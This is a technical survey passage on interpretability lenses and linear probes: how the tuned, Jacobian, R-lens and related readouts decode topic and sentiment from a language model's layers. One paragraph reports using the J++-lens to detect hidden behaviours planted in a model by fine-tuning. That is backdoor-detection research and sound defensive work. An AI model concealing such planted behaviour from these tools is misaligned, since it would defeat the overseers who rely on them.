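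A tuned lens translator could correct the coordinates perfectly and still recover only a word's lexical sentiment, without the effect of negation. Let p be +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative word, and let n be −1 if the word is negated and +1 otherwise. The contextual sentiment is p × n. Suppose an early state contains p and n as separate numbers, and a tenth of the words are negated, regardless of polarity. The affine map with the smallest squared error is then 0.8p, which gives "awful" and "not awful" the same score of −0.8. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, but it has the same difficulty representing a product of two features.

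### A lens that learns to give the answer

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to predict the model's final output, which is also why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the lens as "too good at its job" because it could use early signals to predict the type of token the answer would be, then return the most likely token of that type at every later layer. On a question that requires the intermediate step "Mars" to reach the answer "red", it returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. On a protein sequence, it returned the next letter, while the Jacobian lens showed steps in the model's recognition of the protein. The intermediate words sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's list, below predictions of the output.

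This behaviour follows from the loss. After "By the time the credits rolled, I wanted my two hours", the model should assign nearly all its probability to "back". If the lens put 30% of its probability on "boring", "movie" and "regret", which are almost impossible as next words, its loss would rise by about half a bit. Training therefore pushes the lens to remove words that would reveal topic or sentiment.

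Predictions also contain information about topic. A film review makes "movie" more likely at many positions, so a word-set score pooled over all positions might separate film reviews from match reports. However, the score would measure which words the text makes likely, and the final layer gives that information more accurately. Success at an early layer would show that the topic can be predicted from the early state, not that the model has represented it in a form the lens can translate into words.

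### The bias term in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the logit lens and the tuned lens in the first third of the model. The two lenses' vectors pointed in similar directions there, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their readouts hardly ever agreed. When they removed the tuned lens's bias, b_l, the difference between the readouts fell almost to zero. They concluded that the matrix A_l was effectively the identity, that the tuned lens's better predictions came from b_l alone, and that the lens was therefore "ignoring the input".

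The last step goes too far if it refers to the whole readout. With A_l equal to the identity, the tuned lens's score for token w is

[Γu_w · h_l + Γu_w · b_l] / r(h_l + b_l)

The second term in the brackets is the same for every text, but the first still depends on the input, as in the logit lens. Suppose the first term gives one review a word-set score of +0.5 and another a score of −0.7, and the bias adds −2 to both. The scores before the division are then −1.5 and −2.7. Both reviews now look negative, but their scores still differ by 1.2. Dividing by a larger r would shrink this gap but not remove it.

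The tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens does not depend on the input. A large bias could also make the lens's top predictions nearly the same for every text. Researchers could test this by giving the lens an early state from a different text. If its predictions got no worse, they would not depend on the input in practice.

The result may also depend on the model. Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens to Pythia 12B on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The lens's predictions became very confident in early layers after the phrase "It was the best of times". A constant bias could not produce a jump in confidence after one particular phrase.

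The finding still weakens the case for the tuned lens, because a lens that ignored the input could improve on some of the same measures. A lens that returned each token's average frequency for every text would have zero bias on Belrose and colleagues' measure, and its perplexity could be far below that of a badly skewed logit lens. Gains on these measures in early layers are therefore weak evidence that the tuned lens reads anything about the text.

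Early layers may still have a basis mismatch. In Belrose and colleagues' procedure, the matrix starts at the identity, and training changes it only where that improves next-word predictions. A review's tone changes the likely next word at relatively few positions, so correcting a rotated sentiment direction might improve those predictions very little. Common tokens also dominate the KL divergence used to compare readouts, so a large relative change in the probability of "tedious" would barely affect it if that probability were one in a million.

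Comparing a text's word-set scores with those of other texts at the same layer removes most of the bias term's effect. Where A_l is close to the identity, the remaining signal is essentially the logit lens's, which a researcher could get without training a translator. If neither lens then separates favourable reviews from hostile ones, the sentiment may still lie along a direction that was not useful for the translator's next-word training.

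## The Jacobian lens and its variants

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show that output rather than the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens needs no such training because its correction is calculated from the model's derivatives. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change in the residual stream would alter the model's final states. They average this effect over ordinary text and use the average to translate the layer's states before applying the unembedding.

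### From a small change to a readout

Let h_(l,t) be the residual stream at layer l and token position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The later layers carry this change forward. It alters the final state at position t and also the final states at later positions, whose attention can reach back to t. Earlier positions stay the same. For a small δ, the effect at a position t′ (either t itself or a later one) is

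change in h_(L,t′) ≈ K δ, where K = ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

K is a Jacobian, like the matrices Fernando and Guitchounts computed, but it covers all layers from l to the end and includes what attention carries between words. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which dimension i of the final state changes with dimension j of the early state.

Every prompt and every pair of positions has its own K. Averaging over prompts, over positions t, and over positions t′ from t onwards gives one matrix per layer:

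J_l = average of K

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J_l = I, the identity matrix. For a token w, the lens vector is Γu_w in the logit lens and J_lᵀΓu_w in the Jacobian lens. In both, the ranking depends only on the inner product of each lens vector with h_l. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, interpret J_lᵀΓu_w as the direction at layer l that most increases the model's tendency to produce w, at that position or later, if the normalisation factor stays fixed.

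A word's score in this readout therefore means something different from its score in the logit lens. In the sentence about the credits, a high score for "boring" at "hours" would mean that a state like this one, in ordinary texts, tends to make the model say "boring" immediately or later. The word wouldn't have to fit after "my two hours". This suits topic and sentiment, which the model may express several sentences later or not at all.

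Murphy and Brostow also show algebraically how the lens corrects for basis mismatch. Suppose a model stores A h_l at layer l instead of h_l, for some invertible matrix A, and the next layers undo the change. The model's output stays the same, and the average Jacobian becomes J_l A⁻¹. The lens then computes J_l A⁻¹ A h_l = J_l h_l, so its readout doesn't change either. The logit lens would read A h_l directly and might return different words. In the earlier two-dimensional example, J_l is M, and the lens correctly returns "good". But real models are nonlinear, so J_l averages many different matrices and may not match the one that applies to a given text.

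### The missing constant

A first-order approximation of a function f around a reference state h₀ has two parts:

f(h) ≈ J h + [f(h₀) − J h₀]

The Jacobian lens keeps J h and drops the bracketed constant, so it multiplies the whole state by a matrix that describes small changes. The tuned lens has a bias term that can supply this constant.

In a made-up example that ignores normalisation, an early layer stores a review's tone as a number x, and the later layers turn x into a final word-set score of 2x − 1. The derivative is 2, so the Jacobian lens gives 2x, without the constant −1. For a review with x = 0.3, the lens gives +0.6, while the model's final score is −0.4. For a review with x = 0.1, the lens gives +0.2, while the final score is −0.8. The lens gets both signs wrong, but the two reviews differ by 0.4 in both the lens scores and the final scores. Comparing a text's score with those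 of other texts therefore largely makes up for the missing constant, though it can't correct a wrong slope.

### Fitting the lens

Gurnee and colleagues fit their default lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like that used in pretraining. The procedure for each sequence is:

1. Run the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one dimension i of the final state, set its gradient to 1 at every position, and backpropagate to all the earlier layers.
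3. At each layer, average the resulting gradients over positions. This average is row i of the sequence's Jacobian for that layer.
4. Repeat for every other dimension.

Averaging these matrices over the 1,000 sequences, entry by entry, gives J_l.

Backpropagation computes the derivatives of one number with respect to everything before it, so each output dimension needs its own pass. But a single pass covers all layers and all pairs of positions. A 128-token sequence has 8,256 pairs in which the target is at or after the source, and setting the gradient at every position sums their effects.

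This procedure sums over target positions, although the formula for J_l uses an average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes the discrepancy and adds that the reference code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where the states have unusual statistics. If the average weights every pair of source and target positions equally, the sum differs from it only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. If the average weights every source position equally, the sum gives extra weight to early positions, because they have more positions after them.

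For a model of width 4,096, the default recipe takes 1,000 forward passes and about 4.1 million backward passes (4,096 per forward pass). Batching many dimensions together is faster but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. At 128 tokens per pass, the total is about 524 million tokens, eight times the 66 million that Belrose and colleagues used to train the tuned lens. Each token also needs a backward pass through the model's layers, which the tuned lens avoids. The result is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers per layer, and reading a state takes one extra matrix multiplication.

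Using fewer prompts reduces the computation needed to fit the lens. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the Jacobian lens did better than the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and more data brought modest gains. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) also reduces the computation, by backpropagating from random directions instead of single dimensions. Backpropagating from a random vector c gives J_lᵀc. Multiplying this by cᵀ gives a very noisy estimate of J_lᵀ that is correct on average, so averaging over many random vectors recovers the matrix. *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made lenses, includes one for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, fitted with 32 random projections over 1,000 prompts.

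| Recipe at width 4,096 | Prompts | Passes per prompt | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 |
| Smallest that beat the other lenses | 10 | 4,096 | 40,960 |
| Random projections | 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 |

The last row assumes one backward pass per projection. None of these recipes uses labels for topic or sentiment.

### What averaging keeps and what it removes

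Averaging the Jacobian over many texts is supposed to separate a state's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one text. For example, strengthening a state that represents a spider might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "silk" more likely in a question about webs, while in many other texts it might simply make "spider" more likely. The Jacobian for the first question would link the state to "eight". Over a thousand texts, the effects specific to each text should mostly cancel and leave "spider".

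Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the response to a small change along v. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is near 1 if the response points the same way at every later position and near 0 if the responses cancel out. The context coherence, ρ_c, measures the same kind of agreement between texts. Suppose that one direction has a response of size 10, a lag coherence of 0.9 and a context coherence of 0.1. Its effect in the lens is 0.9. A direction with a response of only 2 and coherences of 0.9 has an effect of 1.62, so the lens favours it even though the model responds five times as strongly to the other one. (Ostrow and colleagues average only over later positions, leaving out the effect on the current one.)

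This formula suggests that the lens should read topic better than contextual sentiment. Ostrow and colleagues give a document's overall topic as an example of high lag coherence, because it affects later positions in a similar way, and the type of the current word as an example of low lag coherence. Their example of a context effect is a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model must process every feature differently. Negation has a similar effect on a word or two.

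In the earlier example of a negated word, later layers multiply the word's polarity p by a number n that marks negation. The derivative of p × n with respect to p is n, which averages 0.8 because a tenth of the words are negated. The derivative with respect to n is p, which averages zero if positive and negative words are equally common. The Jacobian lens therefore returns 0.8p, the same as the best affine map, so taking derivatives instead of training doesn't help separate "awful" from "not awful". If the model had already combined p and n before layer l, the lens could read the result.

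Evidence for the theory's predictions comes mainly from small artificial tasks. Ostrow and colleagues generated sequences from hidden states that moved around rings, controlling how long each state lasted and how fast it turned. They could predict the order in which features would appear in the lens, for both an ideal statistical predictor and a trained transformer. They also compared the average Jacobian with individual Jacobians halfway through the layers of four open language models. They found that its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, could differ greatly from those of individual Jacobians. They used topic and opposite day only as illustrations and did not measure either in a language model.

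Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses for other kinds of content. An ω-J-lens multiplies the response at a distance of τ tokens by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω = 0 leaves the average unchanged. With ω = π, the factor alternates between 1 and −1 from one token to the next, so a steady response, such as the response to a topic, would cancel out, while an alternating one would remain. They demonstrate this selectivity on the artificial task.

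### Changing the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues varied most of the choices in how the Jacobian lens is computed, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used prompts that require an unstated intermediate word, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet, and counted how often the lens ranked that word near the top. They also removed the hidden state's component along the word's lens vector and measured how much the model's output changed.

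For Sonnet 4.5, they end the derivative at the state before the last layer by default, because including that layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. They suggest that the last layer mainly adjusts the next-word probabilities and carries less meaning. With mean aggregation, stopping one layer early recovered slightly more intermediate words than the alternatives.

A second variant freezes the attention patterns by blocking gradients through attention's queries and keys. In the default lens, a change at "awful" can affect later words by changing what attention copies from that position and how strongly later positions attend to it. The variant includes only the change in what is copied. This sometimes gave lens vectors with a larger effect on the model's output.

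Variants can also differ in their target positions. A present-only lens measures a state's effect on the current position alone, with attention between positions switched off, which makes it more like the logit lens. A future-only lens excludes the current position and measures the state's effect on later ones. It suits topic better, because the topic of a film review should make film words more likely throughout the rest of the text.

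Finally, each entry can be a median instead of a mean, which limits the influence of a few prompts or positions with very large derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues also considered excluding positions and prompts with outlying values. Results were broadly similar across the recipes. Leaving out each sequence's first tokens, or the positions just before punctuation and other non-alphanumeric tokens, did not meaningfully improve the results.

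These comparisons provide little evidence about early layers. The test for intermediate words counts a success if the word ranks highly at any layer, so a recipe could score well without returning anything useful in the first third of the layers. The intermediate words are also steps towards an answer, unlike the tone of a review that the model is only reading.

### A least-squares interpretation

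*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, an August 2026 analysis by researchers at Alibaba, gives another account of what J_l approximates. Let y be the average of the final states from the current position onwards. The affine map that best predicts y from h_l, in the sense of least squares, is W* h_l + b*, where

W* = Cov(y, h_l) Cov(h_l)⁻¹

Stein's lemma shows that if the states h_l are Gaussian and y is a smooth function of them, the average Jacobian equals W*. The lens would then be the best linear estimate of the model's average future state, without the constant b*.

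The average derivative can differ from the least-squares slope when h is not Gaussian. A one-dimensional example is y = h³, which has derivative 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is instead close to either −1 or +1, with equal probability, then y is almost equal to h, so the least-squares slope is about 1, while the average derivative is still about 3.

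Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are far from Gaussian, since a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. This undermines the exact equality, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives a formula for the resulting gap. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the nonlinear error of the best affine map were smaller in layers closer to the output. The analysis offers this as an explanation for why the lens fails in early layers.

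The trend is plausible, but the formula for the total error is flawed. It adds the squared error in predicted states to the squared difference between two matrices, which has different units. Multiplying the matrix difference by the variation in the states would give a proper prediction error. The large early-layer errors also don't show that topic is unreadable, because a lens can predict most of the final state badly and still get the difference between film words and football words right.

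The least-squares result also weakens the contrast between the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues criticise the tuned lens for relying on correlations instead of causal effects, but under Gaussian conditions the average causal effect equals a regression slope, which summarises correlations. The lenses would still differ, because the tuned lens has a bias term and is fitted to the next-word distribution, while the Jacobian lens measures effects on present and future states. These differences could partly explain why the tuned lens tends to skip ahead.

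### Which positions dominate the average

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* also measures each pair of positions' contribution by the squared size of K, which it calls Jacobian energy. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the energy in a layer. High-energy pairs fell into two patterns. In one, the target was at or near the source position. The paper calls this a short horizon because the state mainly affects the next few words. In the other, one position influenced many later ones or was influenced by many earlier ones. The paper associates such positions with "sparse concepts".

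The analysis found that same-position effects were especially prominent in later layers, so the claim that the lens mostly predicts nearby words is strongest there. In early layers, energy was less concentrated, so more pairs contribute to J_l. Total energy was also larger in early layers, because an early change passes through more layers.

The proposed improvement is to keep only the pairs with the most energy. The researchers fitted each version on the same 200 examples from Wikipedia text and tested it on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate words. They counted the layer-and-position combinations whose top ten tokens included the intermediate word. They also measured how many consecutive layers, counting back from the end, ranked the actual next word first. The averages over the six tasks were:

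| Pairs used in the average | Readouts with the intermediate word | Final layers with the next word first |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except same position | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the number of readouts with the intermediate word by 18%. The number rose from 40.07 to 48.40 on the multilingual prompts but fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35, on two-step questions. The researchers also removed the same-position effects to leave the sparse concepts, but this made both measures worse. They conclude that the two patterns are harder to separate than the energy plots suggested.

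The filter keeps exactly the large derivatives that Gurnee and colleagues considered excluding as outliers. Large derivatives might mark the positions where the model uses a concept, or they might be numerical artifacts, and energy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. The results cover only one model, and the researchers describe the work as unfinished. The count combines all layers, so the extra readouts may all come from the middle and late layers.

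### Changing the derivative

Other methods average different derivatives or don't average at all. Gurnee and colleagues compare their lens with earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used Jacobians to build a separate linear map for each relation between a subject and an object. For example, the map for "plays the instrument" takes the model's representation of Miles Davis to "trumpet". Each map covers one relation that the researcher chose in advance, while J_l describes effects on the model's output in general.

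One variant skips the averaging and uses the Jacobian for a single input. Golden points out that if a network has only ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, and linear layers without biases, multiplying an input by the Jacobian at that input gives the network's exact output. No constant is missing in that case, but each text needs a new matrix, and that matrix shows how the model computed this particular output, not which outputs a state generally makes likely. Jet expansions instead keep the constant by using a jet, a truncated Taylor series that can also include terms beyond the first order.

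The R-lens applies a similar idea to transformers and still averages over texts. The post that introduced it, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suspects that errors accumulate as gradients pass back through many layers, which would affect early layers most. It therefore treats some factors in the model as constants during backpropagation, following a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The model's forward computation doesn't change. There are three rules:

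- The scale factor in each normalisation counts as a constant.
- The feedforward blocks use an activation function, SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z), and the sigmoid factor counts as a constant.
- Where a block multiplies two signals together, each receives half of the usual gradient.

The post presents the rules as a way to limit errors, but they also make up for the missing constant. The lens multiplies the whole state by a derivative, and for these operations the ordinary derivative gives the wrong output. At z = −2, SiLU returns −0.24, but its ordinary derivative times z is +0.18, which has the wrong sign. With the sigmoid held constant, the product equals SiLU's output. If a block multiplies 2 by 3, the ordinary derivatives give 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, and halving them gives the correct 6. The error is most extreme for normalisation. Doubling a state leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the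 ordinary derivative times the state is zero. With the scale factor held constant, the product equals the true output.

These products are exact only for the text whose factors the lens uses. Averaging over texts replaces those factors with typical ones, and the R-lens doesn't change attention, so it shouldn't be expected to solve the negation problem.

The R-lens has the most direct early-layer tests of any variant. The post used five kinds of prompt, including misspelled words, two-step questions, and short passages that evoke a concept without naming it. One passage, meant to evoke "fame", describes a woman whom strangers whisper about and film with their phones. For each layer, the researchers checked whether the expected word was among the lens's top ten at a chosen position. On average over the first half of the layers, the R-lens beat the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest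 dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token). The largest gain was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters.

On 30 two-step questions, the post also removed the intermediate word's lens vector from the model's states in the first half of the layers. In all but the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, removing R-lens vectors lowered accuracy more than removing Jacobian-lens or logit-lens vectors, which suggests that the models use the directions the R-lens finds.

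Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. According to the model card *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and one other mixture-of-experts model use extra rules, chosen because they gave the best readouts. If the researchers used the same prompts to choose the rules and to compare the lenses, the comparison would overstate the advantage for those models. The average gain also covers the first half of the layers, so part of it could come from layers between 33% and 50% of the way through the model rather than from the first third.

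*U-Space* used both lenses for an unrelated task, measuring a model's uncertainty. The results were strongly correlated across layers, and the R-lens gave no improvement in the early ones, though the comparison used a single random seed. Better word readouts may therefore not help with every property, and the post's five tasks don't include sentiment.

### Averaging by cluster

The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines the R-lens's modified derivatives with a different average. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters of similar states and computes an average Jacobian for each cluster. It then adds the eight matrices together with weights:

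J_l⁺⁺ = w₁J_(l,1) + … + w₈J_(l,8)

Ayonrinde and Lindsey choose the weights, which can be negative, so that the lens returns the right intermediate word on labelled questions, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. After that, the clusters are no longer used, and the lens applies the same combined matrix to every state.

Using labels makes the J++-lens a little more like a probe. It has only eight weights per layer, so it is far less able than a tuned lens to learn the answers, but the labels could still make it better at reading some content than other content. Weights that work well for organs and planets may not work best for a reviewer's opinion.

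*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested whether the lens could help find hidden behaviours planted in a model through fine-tuning. The researchers extracted directions from the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights and translated them into words. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of the 12, but it seldom helped when the researchers combined all the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

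### Concepts longer than one token

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens to cover words and phrases longer than a single token. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without using it. They averaged the model's states at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and adjusted for how the states normally vary. The resulting vector separates contexts where the model is about to produce the word from other contexts. By Stein's lemma, it should resemble a Jacobian lens vector under ideal conditions.

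On a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens returned the fragment "black", while the template lens returned "blackmail". The template lens's readouts also stayed good for words of up to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens's became much worse. But in early layers the template lens sometimes skipped intermediate steps and returned the answer, as the tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues also had to filter out a few words that ranked highly on many unrelated texts.

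Gurnee and colleagues also trained an oracle lens on Claude Haiku 4.5 to avoid relying on a fixed list of phrases. An auxiliary model proposes phrases, and a second model converts each one into a template vector. Training rewards the first model for phrases whose vectors add up to something close to the original state. In principle, this lens could return a phrase like "mild disappointment with a sequel". The phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the states, after the same kind of adjustment. At most positions they looked like continuations of the text, but at full stops and line breaks they were often comments on the situation, so the end of a sentence would be a sensible place to look for a reviewer's opinion. The example readouts were taken at 67% of the model's depth.

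*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces the Concept Lens, which takes less compute and needs no auxiliary models. It takes promising first tokens, such as "black", from an existing lens and has the model complete them given the original text, which might produce "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed, unrelated prompt, extracts the model's representation of it, and compares that with the state being read. This comparison is important because the model could produce a phrase from the text alone, even if the state didn't contain it.

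On 2,400 prompts in each of five models, the method ranked the right concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time when the first tokens came from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% of the time when they came from the R-lens. The rate for the template lens was 21.7%. Most of the misses occurred because the method did not propose the right candidate. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, the method ranked it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts.

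One of the paper's examples is close to contextual sentiment. The researchers placed the same phrase in a sarcastic conversation and a sincere one, and "humour or irony" ranked much higher in the sarcastic one. Counting the words in the phrase could not distinguish the two cases. However, the main tests of the Concept Lens covered a preselected range of middle layers, and the method requires a single-token lens to be able to find the first tokens.

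## The case for probes: where topic and sentiment sit across the layers

A vocabulary lens can miss a passage's topic or sentiment if the model represents it along directions that don't favour any particular word. Researchers who take this possibility seriously prefer probes, which learn their directions from labelled examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that favourable and hostile reviews differ by 3 units on average along one direction in an early layer, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A probe that finds this direction classifies about 93% of the reviews correctly. Suppose also that the direction a lens uses for its word-set score has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the probe's direction. The groups then differ by only 0.15 units along the lens's direction. If the standard deviation there is also 1, the lens classifies about 53% correctly, barely better than guessing,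 even though the layer contains the sentiment information.

### One direction for sentiment

The most detailed evidence for an early sentiment direction comes from Tigges and colleagues, who worked mainly with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They built short reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling both gaps with positive words or both with negative ones. At each layer, they took the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones.

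The researchers looked for a sentiment direction in several ways. K-means sorts the states into two clusters without labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. Logistic regression is an ordinary linear probe trained on the labels. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction along which swapping the states' components changes the model's answer most. In the first layer of Pythia 2.8B, the directions from these three methods had cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.95, while a random direction had a similarity below 0.02 with each. Agreement was weaker in some other models. In StableLM 3B, the k-means and DAS directions had a similarity of only 0.30, so a single sentiment direction fits some models better than others.

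To test the first-layer directions on ordinary web text, the researchers measured how far each token's state lay along them and asked GPT-4 to label the token's sentiment in context. They classified only the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end; those in between were mostly neutral. Accuracy was 81% to 93% in Gemma 2B and 68% to 91% in StableLM 3B, depending on the method. For GPT-2 small, the published range is 81% to 90%, but the paper gives the same five figures for Pythia 2.8B, so one set is probably mislabelled. An earlier version of the study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), reported 78% to 89% for GPT-2 small.

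Tigges and colleagues also tested, at every layer, whether clusters fitted to adjectives could classify other kinds of word, including adverbs from sentences such as "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination".

| Depth | GPT-2 small, verbs | GPT-2 small, adverbs | GPT-2 medium, verbs | GPT-2 medium, adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (input) | 83% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 17% | 100% | 61% | 100% | 47% |
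| 33% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 66% |
| 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% | 58% |
| 83% | 100% | 61% | 100% | 84% |
| 100% | 58% | 32% | 58% | 50% |

The direction works for verbs almost from the start, but for adverbs it begins at chance, improves by a third of the way through the layers, and then fluctuates. The adverb percentages are all multiples of 1/38, which suggests that the test used only 38 adverbs, so chance alone could move a result by about 8 points. Adverbs could also carry sentiment at the input and still score exactly 50%. If adverbs as a class lay closer to one cluster, the method would give them all the same label and get half of them right.

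### Whether the model uses the direction

Tigges and colleagues tested the direction's causal role by directional patching. Let d be a direction of length 1, h the state from one review, and h′ the state from a review with the opposite sentiment. The patch replaces h with

h + [(h′ − h) · d] d

This changes the component along d and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In Pythia 1.4B, patching the DAS direction reversed the model's answer on all the template reviews, which used adjectives that were not used to find the direction. Patching the logistic regression direction reversed 86% of the answers, and patching a random direction reversed none. On phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence film reviews, patching the DAS direction reversed 53.5% of answers, compared with 17% for logistic regression and 0.6% for a random direction.

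These are the best results from any layer, and on SST the best layers were usually near the middle. Tigges and colleagues point out that a direction inherited directly from the word embeddings should have worked best in the first or last layer. They tentatively suggest that models form a more abstract representation of sentiment in the intermediate layers.

They also removed the DAS direction from Pythia 2.8B at every token and every layer. They used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% on SST and to 57% on longer reviews from the film site IMDB, where guessing would get 50%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy on SST by less than one percentage point. Because they removed the direction from all the layers at once, the experiment doesn't show at which layers the model relies on it.

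Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of the total loss, lowering SST accuracy to 82%, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, where the model stores the sentiment of a phrase at a neutral token and uses it later.

They also tested this with short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to say how one of them feels about an invitation. They replaced the information that attention copies from chosen positions with information from a story with the preferences reversed. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38% when applied to the phrases before the commas, and by 37% when applied to the commas and full stops. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. These results are another reason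 to look for a clause's sentiment at its punctuation, if the model has already written it there.

### Probes in newer models

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and one set of texts labelled with six emotions. They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of turning a text's token states into one vector, including taking the last token's state, averaging over all the tokens, and joining that average to the highest and lowest values in each dimension.

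The best results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Dataset | Pooled over tokens | Depth | Last token only | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.1% | 13% | 95.3% | 47% |
| IMDB | 95.8% | 16% | 92.7% | 38% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 92.0% | 31% (tied with 47%) | 91.8% | 47% |
| Emotion (six classes) | 86.9% | 3% | 68.9% | 16% |

The depths count the model's 32 blocks. The 3% result for emotion therefore comes from the output of the very first block.

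Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is clearest in the middle layers. Their last-token results fit this, but with pooling, the two larger models did just as well in the first third of their layers as in the middle. On SST-2, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.05% at 13% of its depth and 95.99% at 47%, a difference of one sentence out of 1,821. Twelve classifiers, six pooling methods and 32 layers give 2,304 combinations, so small differences between the top scores mean little. In these results, pooled accuracy is already high in the early layers and changes little with depth.

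The last token gets information about the rest of the text only through attention, so probing it better tests whether the model has gathered the sentiment in one place. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes on this token at five depths, using about 400,000 Reddit-style texts, each labelled neutral or with one of six emotions. Random guessing would get 14% right.

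| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the layers. The probes may have scored at chance at the input simply because every text ended with the same token, rather than because the words lacked emotion. A chat template adds such a token, and if the layer-by-layer probes used one, the input vector at that position was identical for every text and no probe could have beaten chance. They may have used one, since their final-layer accuracies nearly match those of Zhang and Zhong's probes on texts in a chat template.

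The texts may also have made emotions easier to detect than they would be in natural writing. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, supplied the labels, rewrote neutral comments to express a chosen emotion, and generated about 60,000 more examples. Zhang and Zhong note that the rewriting often added descriptive language, so emotional words may have revealed many of the answers.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also trained linear probes on the last token and found that accuracy peaked around the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy stopped improving after layer 10 of 16.

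### What the words alone give away

High accuracy in an early layer may only mean that the words of the text are easy to classify. This is easiest to see at the input, before any layer has processed the text. Let e_t be the embedding of token t in a text of T tokens. A linear probe with direction v and constant b gives the averaged embeddings the score

v · (e_1 + … + e_T) / T + b = (v · e_1 + … + v · e_T) / T + b

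The right-hand side is the average of one fixed number per word, v · e_t, plus a constant. The probe has learned a sentiment dictionary, with a negative number for "awful" and a positive one for "wonderful", and it ignores word order. Such a classifier can do well on film reviews without using any of the transformer's layers.

The probe can't handle negation. To rank "The film was good" above "The film was awful", it has to give "good" a higher number than "awful". To rank "The film was not awful" above "The film was not good", it has to give "awful" the higher number, because "not" adds the same amount to both sentences. No choice of v does both, so the probe must rank one pair wrongly.

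A harder test uses the same words in a different order:

- The film was good, not awful.
- The film was awful, not good.

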